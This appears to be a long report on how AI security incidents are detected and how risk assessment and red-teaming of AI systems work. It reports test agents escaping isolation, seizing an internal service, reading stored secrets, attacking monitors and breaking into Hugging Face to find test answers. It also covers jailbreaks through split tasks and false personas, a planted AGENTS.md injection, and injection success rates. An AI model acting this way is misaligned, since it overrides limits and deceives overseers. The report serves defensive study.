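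An assessor could have found the weakness earlier without knowing the particular trick. Willison writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the same pattern had already appeared in a dozen products. He looks for systems that combine access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. An assessor who checked Copilot would have found all three, and Microsoft could then have removed one, for example by stopping Copilot from putting links to unfamiliar addresses in its answers.

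### GTG-1002: a spying campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service, which it described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (The Hacker News, 2025). Some of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts and added new ways to flag such attacks.

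The attackers were Claude's users, so they already had access and only needed to get past its safeguards. MITRE, a US research organisation that keeps a public catalogue of cyberattacks, describes how they split the work into separate tasks and gave Claude false personas. A task seen on its own can look like legitimate security testing.

If MITRE is right to date the campaign to September, Anthropic noticed it within about two weeks. Anthropic could also see more of the campaign than the victims could, because requests aimed at all 30 targets passed through its service, while each target saw only the activity on its own network. An earlier assessment could have tested whether Anthropic's detectors would flag an attack split across many requests. If they did not, the remedy would be to score an account's whole history, as the cumulative-sum test does, in addition to single requests.

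Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, while MITRE more cautiously describes an actor with a "likely China nexus". Accounts also differ in emphasis on how much the AI did by itself. The Hacker News describes a large-scale attack without major human intervention, and MITRE gives more attention to the people who divided up the tasks and wrote the prompts. Both descriptions could be accurate, but outsiders cannot easily judge because the best evidence, the attackers' conversations with Claude, is private.

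### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, on how well they could find and exploit software flaws. The tests ran with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Although nobody at OpenAI had told them to, agents built on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to their test.

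Both companies published accounts, so outsiders can compare what the victim and the source of the attack knew on each day.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff shut down a compromised internal service | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 11 July | | Agents enter the production systems |
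| 13 July | | Staff cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A third alert leads staff to start stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials and contact the company | Staff confirm that they had already replaced two of the credentials |
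| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face noticed the attack through automated detection. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security data, and several signals together revealed the break-in. The signals had to be combined because the agents made thousands of failed attempts, which hid the few that worked, and the evidence was spread over several systems, according to a later post-mortem quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

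The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on a Saturday, and the company cut off their access the following Monday, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that it could have responded faster that weekend. Its staff also fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials.

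To find out what the agents had done, staff used AI systems to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Security researchers had the same trouble with Claude Fable 5. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own computers. This also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need one.

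### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's detectors raised an alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network on 27 June. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using an internal software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff decided that the test did not have to stop. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

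On 5 July, after the software store crashed, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. But the people in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or how much it mattered, and the tests resumed two days later. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

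Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The mistake is easier to understand because the test required agents to attack software. Responders could explain hostile activity as part of the test, so they had to judge whether the agents were attacking something outside it.

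The third alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI now advises defenders to expect attacks on the security controls themselves.

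OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the culprit by comparing evidence. While investigating the third alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face's public disclosure four days earlier had probably made the connection easier to see.

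OpenAI's detection time depends on which event it is measured from. Agents took control of the software store on 26 June, and an alert followed the next day. But OpenAI discovered that its models might be responsible only nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A company that published only the one-day figure would appear to have detected the attack quickly.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying what the agents had done. An earlier alert would not have helped if staff had again let the test continue.

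A new rule deals with that problem more directly. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The activity behind the June alert was real, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

An earlier assessment of OpenAI's test environment could have covered what agents might reach through each service they were allowed to use, and how quickly staff could stop every running test. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests across the company. At Hugging Face, an assessor would have had good reason to start with the software that processes datasets from strangers. The agents got in through that software, and the company says AI platforms are especially exposed there.

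### Two attacks on coding assistants

Developers often give a coding agent its instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads automatically. On 22 October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news digest from the anoni.net community, describes the file as an attempt to get Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a harmful software package, which makes it an indirect prompt injection.

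The Chinese edition of the digest, *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026), adds that the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Forever's security product blocked the package before installation. The public library that hosted the package later removed it.

When the researchers found the file, they did not know how it had reached the folder. They pointed out that a website can put a file there without the user clicking anything. Codex follows such files only in folders it trusts, but it trusts any folder the user has worked in. An earlier assessment could have found this risk by listing the folders Codex trusts and checking which ones strangers can add files to.

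A week later, an attacker tampered with the software around a coding assistant, which did not require fooling the model. On 29 October, someone published altered versions of the Claude Code extension, an add-on for code editors, in the marketplace run by the editor company Cursor. The hidden code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension and tried to give the attacker lasting access to the computer. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) credits the discovery to Phorion, a Mac security company.

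The altered versions were available for about 11 hours, and Cursor estimates that they affected at most 5,000 users. Cursor removed the altered versions, temporarily closed the whole marketplace, checked that nobody had altered other extensions, and replaced its keys. This stopped new infections, but the attacker's login key and startup settings could remain on computers that already had the extension until someone cleaned those computers.

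How the attacker got the extension into the marketplace is still in dispute. Phorion's technical chief said it came from Anthropic's official account there. An independent researcher published an article with "Anthropic hacked" in the headline, then added Anthropic's response. An Anthropic employee wrote that nobody had broken into the company's systems or its employees' computers, but that someone had misused access to Cursor's marketplace. By 2 November, neither company had explained publicly how this happened.

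Phorion first named the wrong marketplace and corrected this on 30 October, but Help Net Security's article of the same day contains the error. Phorion also found code aimed at Linux computers, while Cursor lists only Windows and Mac users as affected.

Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so one malicious upload can reach many computers before anyone examines it. Before the attack, assessors could have estimated how many computers were exposed and checked whether the marketplace compares each upload with the developer's own release. This comparison would catch an altered copy unless the attacker could also change the developer's release.

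### Who noticed first

The table has two rows for the Hugging Face break-in because each company detected it separately.

| Incident | Who or what noticed first | Time to detection | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outside researchers | No known attack | About four months from report to fix |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, as the provider | About two weeks at most, by MITRE's dating | Anthropic banned the accounts by mid-November at the latest |
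| Hugging Face, as the victim | Automated alert | About two days at most | About two days after entry |
| Hugging Face, from OpenAI's side | Automated alert, then a match with the victim's evidence | Nine days after entry | Over five and a half hours from the third alert until staff began stopping tests |
| Planted file for Codex | Automated block | Before installation | Immediate on that computer |
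| Altered Claude Code extension | Outside security company | Under 11 hours | About 11 hours in the marketplace, longer on users' computers |

Anthropic's detection of GTG-1002 is hard to attribute to either an automated alert or an analyst, because the company uses both detectors and a team that investigates misuse. In the planted-file case, automation prevented the harm without human intervention. At Hugging Face, automation detected an attack whose traces were too numerous and scattered for people to piece together quickly. At OpenAI, automation alerted people in time, but they had to interpret the alert and twice allowed the testing to continue.

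EchoLeak shows a limit of automated detection. Detectors work by monitoring activity, so they can't find a flaw that nobody has tried to exploit. Someone has to find it by examining the product or trying to attack it.

### Missing incidents

Attacks that nobody notices leave no reports, and companies do not publish everything they notice, so published reports can give a distorted picture of who notices attacks first. Suppose that of 100 attacks in a year, automated detectors catch 30, outside researchers find another 10, and nobody notices the other 60. If companies publish a tenth of what their detectors catch and the researchers publish everything, the public sees 13 reports. Detectors came first in only three of these (23%), although they caught 75% of the attacks that anyone noticed.

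The bias can also favour detectors. Forever Security had a commercial reason to publish a case where its product worked. If the product had missed the file, there might have been no report.

One disclosure can also lead to others. Axios notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Part of that summer's cluster of published incidents could come from companies searching their records more carefully, or becoming more willing to publish what they found, rather than from an increase in incidents.

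Published accounts also change as investigations continue. Dubach describes how Hugging Face weakened one claim about the agents' search for test answers, and how OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on outside services. He considers dated corrections useful because they record what each company knew and when. Anyone who collects incidents therefore has to recheck the original reports after a few months, or the collection will keep early mistakes such as the wrong marketplace in the Claude Code case.

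Five incidents are also too few to estimate how often each kind of detection comes first. An automated alert or block clearly gave the first signal in two, the Hugging Face break-in and the planted file. Even if the five were a random sample of all incidents, the true share first detected this way could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. They are far from random, since each was unusual enough for someone to write about it. To estimate the share properly, researchers would need a defined group of organisations to report every incident, including attacks their software stopped within seconds.

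## Structured judgement: how a regular risk assessment is done

An assessor could have found several of the weaknesses behind these incidents in advance, but only by looking in the right place. A company has far more places to look than it can check, and a risk assessment is a method for choosing among them. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) sets out a procedure. NIST wrote it for US federal computer systems, long before companies gave language models access to their email, but the steps do not depend on the kind of software, and NIST encourages private companies to use them.

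NIST divides a risk assessment into four stages: preparing for it, conducting it, communicating the results and keeping them current. It treats deciding what to do about each risk as a separate activity. A company that assesses its AI office assistant has to do both, which takes eight steps in total.

### The eight steps

The team first sets the scope by writing down what it will examine and which decision the results are for. Here the decision might be whether the assistant may keep sending mail without approval. NIST counts weaknesses in management and suppliers as well as in computers, so the scope should include the firm that supplies the model and the manager who can approve a new tool. The team also decides how to express likelihood and harm, and later gives a reason for each value it chooses. This helps other experts reach the same result from the same data and helps the team compare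 assessments from year to year.

The team next lists the assets and data flows. The assets include the mailboxes, the access keys and the ability to write to customers in an employee's name. Text reaches the model through prompts, mail, attachments, web pages and stored memory, and data can leave through messages, web requests and replies. After mapping these routes, the team can look for any path that leads from a stranger's text, through private data, to an outside address, as EchoLeak's did.

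In the third step, the team names the possible attackers and what each might do. For the assistant, the attackers include strangers who can send it mail, thieves with a stolen password, dishonest employees and anyone who has broken into a supplier. NIST also includes attacks that pass through one organisation to reach another. A team that considers only its own organisation's losses could miss these, because a hijacked assistant that sends planted text to every customer may do its owner little harm at first.

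The team then looks for weaknesses that would let each attack succeed. According to NIST, an assessment can start from the attackers, the assets or the weaknesses. The starting point can affect what the team finds. A team that starts with the incoming mail detector may check how well it reads messages, while a team that starts by asking how the mailbox's contents could get out is more likely to notice that the detector never opens PDFs. Testers can then attack the system to confirm that a suspected weakness is real.

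The fifth step is to estimate likelihood and impact. Likelihood combines how often someone tries an attack and how often an attempt works, which are better estimated separately. Mail logs can help with the first and attack tests with the second. For impact, the team can estimate the cost of investigating a theft, notifying customers and repairing the damage. Each estimate needs a range and a note of its source.

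The sixth step is treatment. The company can remove the risky feature, add a defence, move some of the cost to an insurer or accept the risk. Someone with authority over the budget has to make this choice, and each accepted risk needs a named owner.

In the seventh step, the team writes a report that records these decisions, the assumptions behind the ranking and anything it did not examine.

The eighth and last step is to keep the result current, because NIST describes the validity of any assessment as "bounded in time". It advises organisations to identify risk factors to monitor between assessments. For the assistant, these could be the model version, the list of tools and the number of messages to new addresses.

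NIST is also preparing guidance specific to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The third area also affects assessments of the assistant, because if attackers use AI to write planted emails, an estimate of attempts per year based on last year's logs may be far too low.

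### Attack catalogues

A team that works from memory may list only the attacks it has read about recently. Catalogues of known attacks help to fill the gaps. MITRE's ATLAS, for example, arranges attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage) and technique (how). The team can mark each technique as possible, blocked or irrelevant, and give a reason.

The list is growing quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for the autumn 2025 version. EC-Council, a training company, gives later figures of 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that much of the growth concerns agents and language models. The growth reflects how much MITRE and its partners have catalogued and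 is little guide to how often attacks happen. MITRE now publishes updates monthly, so an assessment should record which version the team used. Checking only the new entries each month takes much less work than reviewing the whole list again.

ATLAS also grades techniques by the evidence behind them. "Feasible" techniques have worked in a research setting, while higher grades require stronger evidence. A small company might deal with the better-established techniques first, but the others could still do harm, since attackers can read the same research.

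Assessors can also use the catalogue to find steps that many attacks share. CTID (2026), a MITRE research centre, mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for techniques that the attackers could not easily do without. Many attacks on the office assistant would need to send data to an outside address, so limiting that one action would reduce the risk from planted emails, poisoned memory and malicious attachments.

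OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes shorter lists. The 2025 edition of its top ten for language-model applications starts with prompt injection and includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. A separate top ten for agents, published in December 2025, starts with the hijacking of an agent's goals and includes misuse of tools, abuse of identities and poisoned memory. These lists suit a first assessment done in an afternoon. Their order reflects general importance, so a risk near the bottom may be the largest for a particular company.

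*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Working through a catalogue of 170 techniques can also become one if the team marks each technique "blocked" without checking that the block works.

### Three scenarios for the office assistant

To compare scenarios, the team can estimate the average loss from each:

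expected loss per year = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose the company chooses three scenarios. A planted email may cause the assistant to send out the contents of a mailbox. A thief with a stolen password may use the assistant to search an employee's mail. A criminal may alter an invoice so that the assistant files it as genuine and the company pays it. The company is considering a detector on outgoing messages. All the figures are invented.

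| Scenario | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss | Chance with detector | Expected loss with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted email | 500 | 1% | $10,000 | $50,000 | 0.2% | $10,000 |
| Stolen password | 10 | 20% | $15,000 | $30,000 | 16% | $24,000 |
| Altered invoice | 20 | 5% | $20,000 | $20,000 | 5% | $20,000 |
| Total | | | | $100,000 | | $54,000 |

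The detector stops 80% of the thefts by planted email. It stops only 20% of those by stolen password, because most of those thieves can read what they want on the screen without sending anything, and it has no effect on the risk from invoices. With the detector in place, planted emails drop from first to last in the ranking of risks, and the company should probably invest next in protecting logins.

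The detector saves $46,000 a year before costs. If it raises eight false alarms on each of 250 working days, and each false alarm costs $10, they cost $20,000 in total. The software costs another $10,000, which leaves a net benefit of $16,000.

The least certain figure is the 500 planted emails. The searches of the public web found few serious attempts to steal data, but they could not count private mail. If the true number is ten times lower or higher, the results change as follows:

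| Planted emails a year | Expected loss without detector | Rank | Expected loss with detector | Rank | Total saved by detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $5,000 | Third | $1,000 | Third | $10,000 |
| 500 | $50,000 | First | $10,000 | Third | $46,000 |
| 5,000 | $500,000 | First | $100,000 | First | $406,000 |

The detector costs three times what it saves if there are 50 emails a year, but saves more than thirteen times its cost if there are 5,000. At the higher volume, planted email is still the largest risk even with the detector in place.

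The company can still decide without knowing exactly how many planted emails it gets. Each one costs $100 on average without the detector and $20 with it, so the detector saves $80 per email, plus $6,000 a year on stolen passwords. It breaks even at 300 planted emails a year. The team therefore only needs to find out whether the number is above or below 300, and a few weeks of shadow deployment might be enough to show that.

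The savings also depend on the detection rate. If attackers learn to evade the detector and it stops only 40% of their attempts, it saves $26,000 at 500 emails a year, which is less than it costs. A team that takes the rate from a test on published attacks should also calculate the savings at a lower rate.

Averages also don't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. A backdoored model that costs $3 million once in a hundred years has an expected loss of $30,000 a year, the same as the stolen passwords. The company could pay for two password thefts every year out of its ordinary budget, but the backdoor might bankrupt it. The report should therefore give the worst plausible loss as well as the average.

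### Uncertain numbers and misleading scores

An organisation's own records may be weaker evidence of attack frequency than they seem. A company that averages 1.5 successful thefts a year still has about a 5% chance of going two years without one. So if a company has recorded no thefts in two years, and each theft costs $10,000, it can rule out only average losses above $15,000 a year with 95% confidence. This assumes that it would have noticed every theft. If it would have noticed only half, the limit doubles to $30,000.

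Errors also compound when the team multiplies the three numbers in the formula. Suppose each number is typically too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 6.7. If all three err in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 27, so when the team calculates an expected loss of $50,000, the true figure could be anywhere from less than $2,000 to more than $1 million.

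Many teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores to avoid false precision. This can make the ranking of risks worse. The scores are ordinal, meaning they show which of two risks is larger but not by how much. Suppose each step up the likelihood scale means ten times as many successful attacks, from 0.01 a year at level 1 to 100 at level 5, and each step up the impact scale means ten times the loss, from $100 to $1 million.

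A backdoor with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5. A leaked price list with likelihood 2 and impact 3 scores 6, so the team would deal with it first. But the backdoor has an expected loss of $10,000 a year (0.01 × $1 million), ten times the price list's $1,000 (0.1 × $10,000). Adding likelihood and impact instead of multiplying them would put these two risks in the right order, but only because every step on both scales is tenfold.

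NIST allows teams to rate risks with numbers, words or a mixture of the two. A team with little data could use words to sort risks into broad groups, then put rough numbers on the few whose fixes would come out of the same budget. Whichever it chooses, it should define what "high" means before it starts.

### How often to assess

Suppose a weakness arises at a random time, assessments come every T days, and each one finds it with probability d. The weakness waits on average T/2 days for the first assessment. Each assessment that misses it adds T days, and the average number of misses is 1/d − 1. The average time it stays open is therefore

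T/2 + T × (1/d − 1) = T × (1/d − 1/2)

| Days between assessments | Chance of finding the weakness each time | Average days open |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60% | 105 |
| 30 | 60% | 35 |
| 90 | 90% | 55 |
| 30 | 20% | 135 |

If monthly assessments are as thorough as quarterly ones, they leave a weakness open for a third as long on average. But a team that assesses three times as often without more staff may look less carefully. If each monthly assessment has less than a 25% chance of finding a weakness, the weakness stays open longer on average than it would with quarterly assessments that each have a 60% chance.

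The formula covers only the time until someone finds the weakness. Repairing it takes additional time, about four months in the case of EchoLeak. The formula also assumes that each assessment has an independent chance of finding the weakness. A team that uses the same checklist every quarter may miss the same weakness each time. Assessing more often would not help in that case, but changing the assessors or their starting point might.

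Software can do part of a risk assessment more often than people can. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers this number typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. A company could run such a search for programming errors every night and have people decide each quarter whether the assistant should have access to the payroll folder.

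Companies introduce many weaknesses when they change their own systems. A company can reassess whenever it adopts a new model, adds a tool, gives the assistant access to new data or suffers an incident. If an assessment on the day of a change finds 60% of the weaknesses the change introduced, those are open for zero days. The other 40% stay open until a regular assessment finds them, which takes 105 days on average with quarterly assessments. The overall average falls from 105 days to 42. Assessing before the change takes effect is better still, because the team can then fix what it finds before anyone can exploit it.

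These reassessments can be small. When the company lets the assistant open PDFs, for example, the team needs to examine only the routes that the new feature adds or extends. The team does need to know about each change, including those the model's supplier makes, so the contract should require notice of new versions. The regular schedule is still necessary because attackers can invent a technique while the company changes nothing, and because several changes that each looked harmless can combine into a weakness.

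### Anthropic's recurring Risk Reports

Some AI developers publish assessments of their own models. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, so the reports deal mainly with weapons, AI systems that sabotage their developers' work, and AI research that speeds up beyond control, rather than with harms such as stolen mailboxes. Jailbreaks are relevant because an attacker could use one to get help with a weapon.

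Anthropic's procedure is much like NIST's. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic describes how it could happen, what the models can do, which safeguards exist and how much risk remains. It then explains whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve the report and send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

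Anthropic also has to list noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what the previous report described. Readers can use this list to check the previous report's claims, which they could not do with a new report alone.

Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. Anthropic decides what counts as significant. Amodei has since proposed a stricter rule for the whole industry, requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally.

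Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows how such an argument can be laid out. The section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that the list of ways things could go wrong is sufficient. A critic can therefore challenge one claim and see which conclusions depend on it. A separate list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which might catch errors but is hardly an independent check.

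The report is 186 pages long and covers an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, compares it with the first report, from February. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

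The August report also corrected a verdict from February. For eleven months, Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. It had not noticed the gap when it wrote the first report. An assessor can miss this kind of fault by confirming that a safeguard exists without checking that it runs on every route. For the office assistant, the assessor would send a harmless test message containing known trigger text through each route and see whether the detector flags it.

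*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the reports as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on self-reporting. The policy requires outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information that a reviewer would need. The Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

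### Whether assessors agree, and whether they are right

To measure agreement properly, researchers would have to give several teams the same system and evidence, then compare their ratings. Reviews of Anthropic's reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, come close, but each involved only two parties and dealt with catastrophe rather than everyday attacks.

In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had seen additional private material, so a lack of access does not fully explain the disagreement. The rating could still be right, because an assessor can reach a correct conclusion with a weak argument.

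The two parties came closer to agreement on the August report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after an investigation with extensive access, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also appeared to have been crossed. Crossing that threshold is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review.

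Even the labels are hard to compare. METR describes February's rating for automated research as "very low", while the security blog gives it as "low" in both reports. A numerical range would have been clearer, but just as hard to justify.

Reviewers' access and independence vary too. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report, and they called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers who see only published reviews cannot tell how often companies use such a veto.

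An outside body can also assess several companies in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Because the assessor and period were the same, differences between the companies' results are less likely to come from differences in method.

Accuracy is harder to test than agreement. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with both a "low" and a "moderate" rating. Predictions about frequent attacks are easier to test. The office team predicted that, without the detector, planted emails would lead to five thefts a year. If 12 happened in a year, the prediction was almost certainly too low, since a true average of five would produce 12 or more only about once in 180 years. For the altered invoices, the team predicted one success a year.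 Three successes would be much weaker evidence that the prediction was too low, because a true average of one would produce three or more in about 8% of years.

Defenders of the method can reply that it is mainly useful for finding scenarios, and less so for the numbers. The office team could find the route from a stranger's email to an outgoing message, and close it by changing the design, without knowing whether to expect 50 attempts a year or 5,000. This reply is weaker when remedies are expensive, because a company that has found forty scenarios and can afford to fix five still has to rank them.

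A company can test this claim too, by counting how many of a year's incidents used a weakness already on the list. If 20 incidents used weaknesses that were open at the last assessment, and the team had listed the weakness in 14 of those cases, the assessment found 70% of those that mattered. That figure is also a rough estimate of d for the interval formula. It is probably too high, because the company cannot count incidents it never noticed, and its detectors may miss the same weaknesses as its assessors.

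## Red-team exercises repeated over time

The team that assessed the office assistant guessed that 1% of planted emails would succeed if the company had no detector. A red-team exercise can measure the success rate instead of guessing it, and repeating the exercise can show whether the rate is falling. The result depends heavily on what the attackers know, how often they may try and what counts as a success, so the organisers have to settle these before the exercise starts.

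### Turning an exercise into a measurement

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and gave the attacker one harmful goal. In one scenario, a user asked about urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

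Participants could write text in only one place, such as an email or a code file. They saw the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-step attacks. However, the results average over participants of very different skill, so an expert could do better.

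A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also checked that the agent's reply did not reveal the attack to the user.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. But participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for scoring, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate among submissions was 12.8%. Success rates from two exercises are comparable only if both use the same denominator.

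Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in all 37 scenarios. The success rate per attempt better measures the risk from an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand companies, while the share of scenarios broken better measures the risk from one who targets a single company and can keep trying for weeks.

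Reports therefore need to give the number of attempts alongside any success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200.

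### Four ways to find attacks

An organisation can use its own specialists, pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find, open a competition to the public, or have software generate the attacks.

| Form | Main cost | Coverage | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Salaries and preparation time | Detailed knowledge of the product, including unreleased features | The team may share the designers' assumptions |
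| Paid bounty | Rewards, and staff to check reports | Outside ideas about a narrow goal | People pursue what pays and avoid what looks too hard |
| Public competition | Prizes, a platform and access to models | Many people, models and scenarios | Effort is uneven, and a few skilled people have a large influence |
| Automated generation | Computing power, especially to train the attacker | Very many attempts, which are easy to repeat | The attacker looks only for what its scoring program rewards |

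Anthropic tested browsing agents in-house against attacks by professional red-teamers. The test covered 129 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports results with and without "auto mode", which combines probes that check incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

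| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Two of these models were easy to hijack without safeguards, so auto mode provided nearly all of their protection. Anthropic chose the tasks, ran the test and sells the product. The table has no false-alarm rates, which a buyer would need to judge how much auto mode inconveniences its users.

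Red-team specialists can also work for a government. The AI Security Institute says its exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to achieve universal jailbreaks. A government team can apply what it learns from testing one company's system to another's, which a company's own staff cannot easily do.

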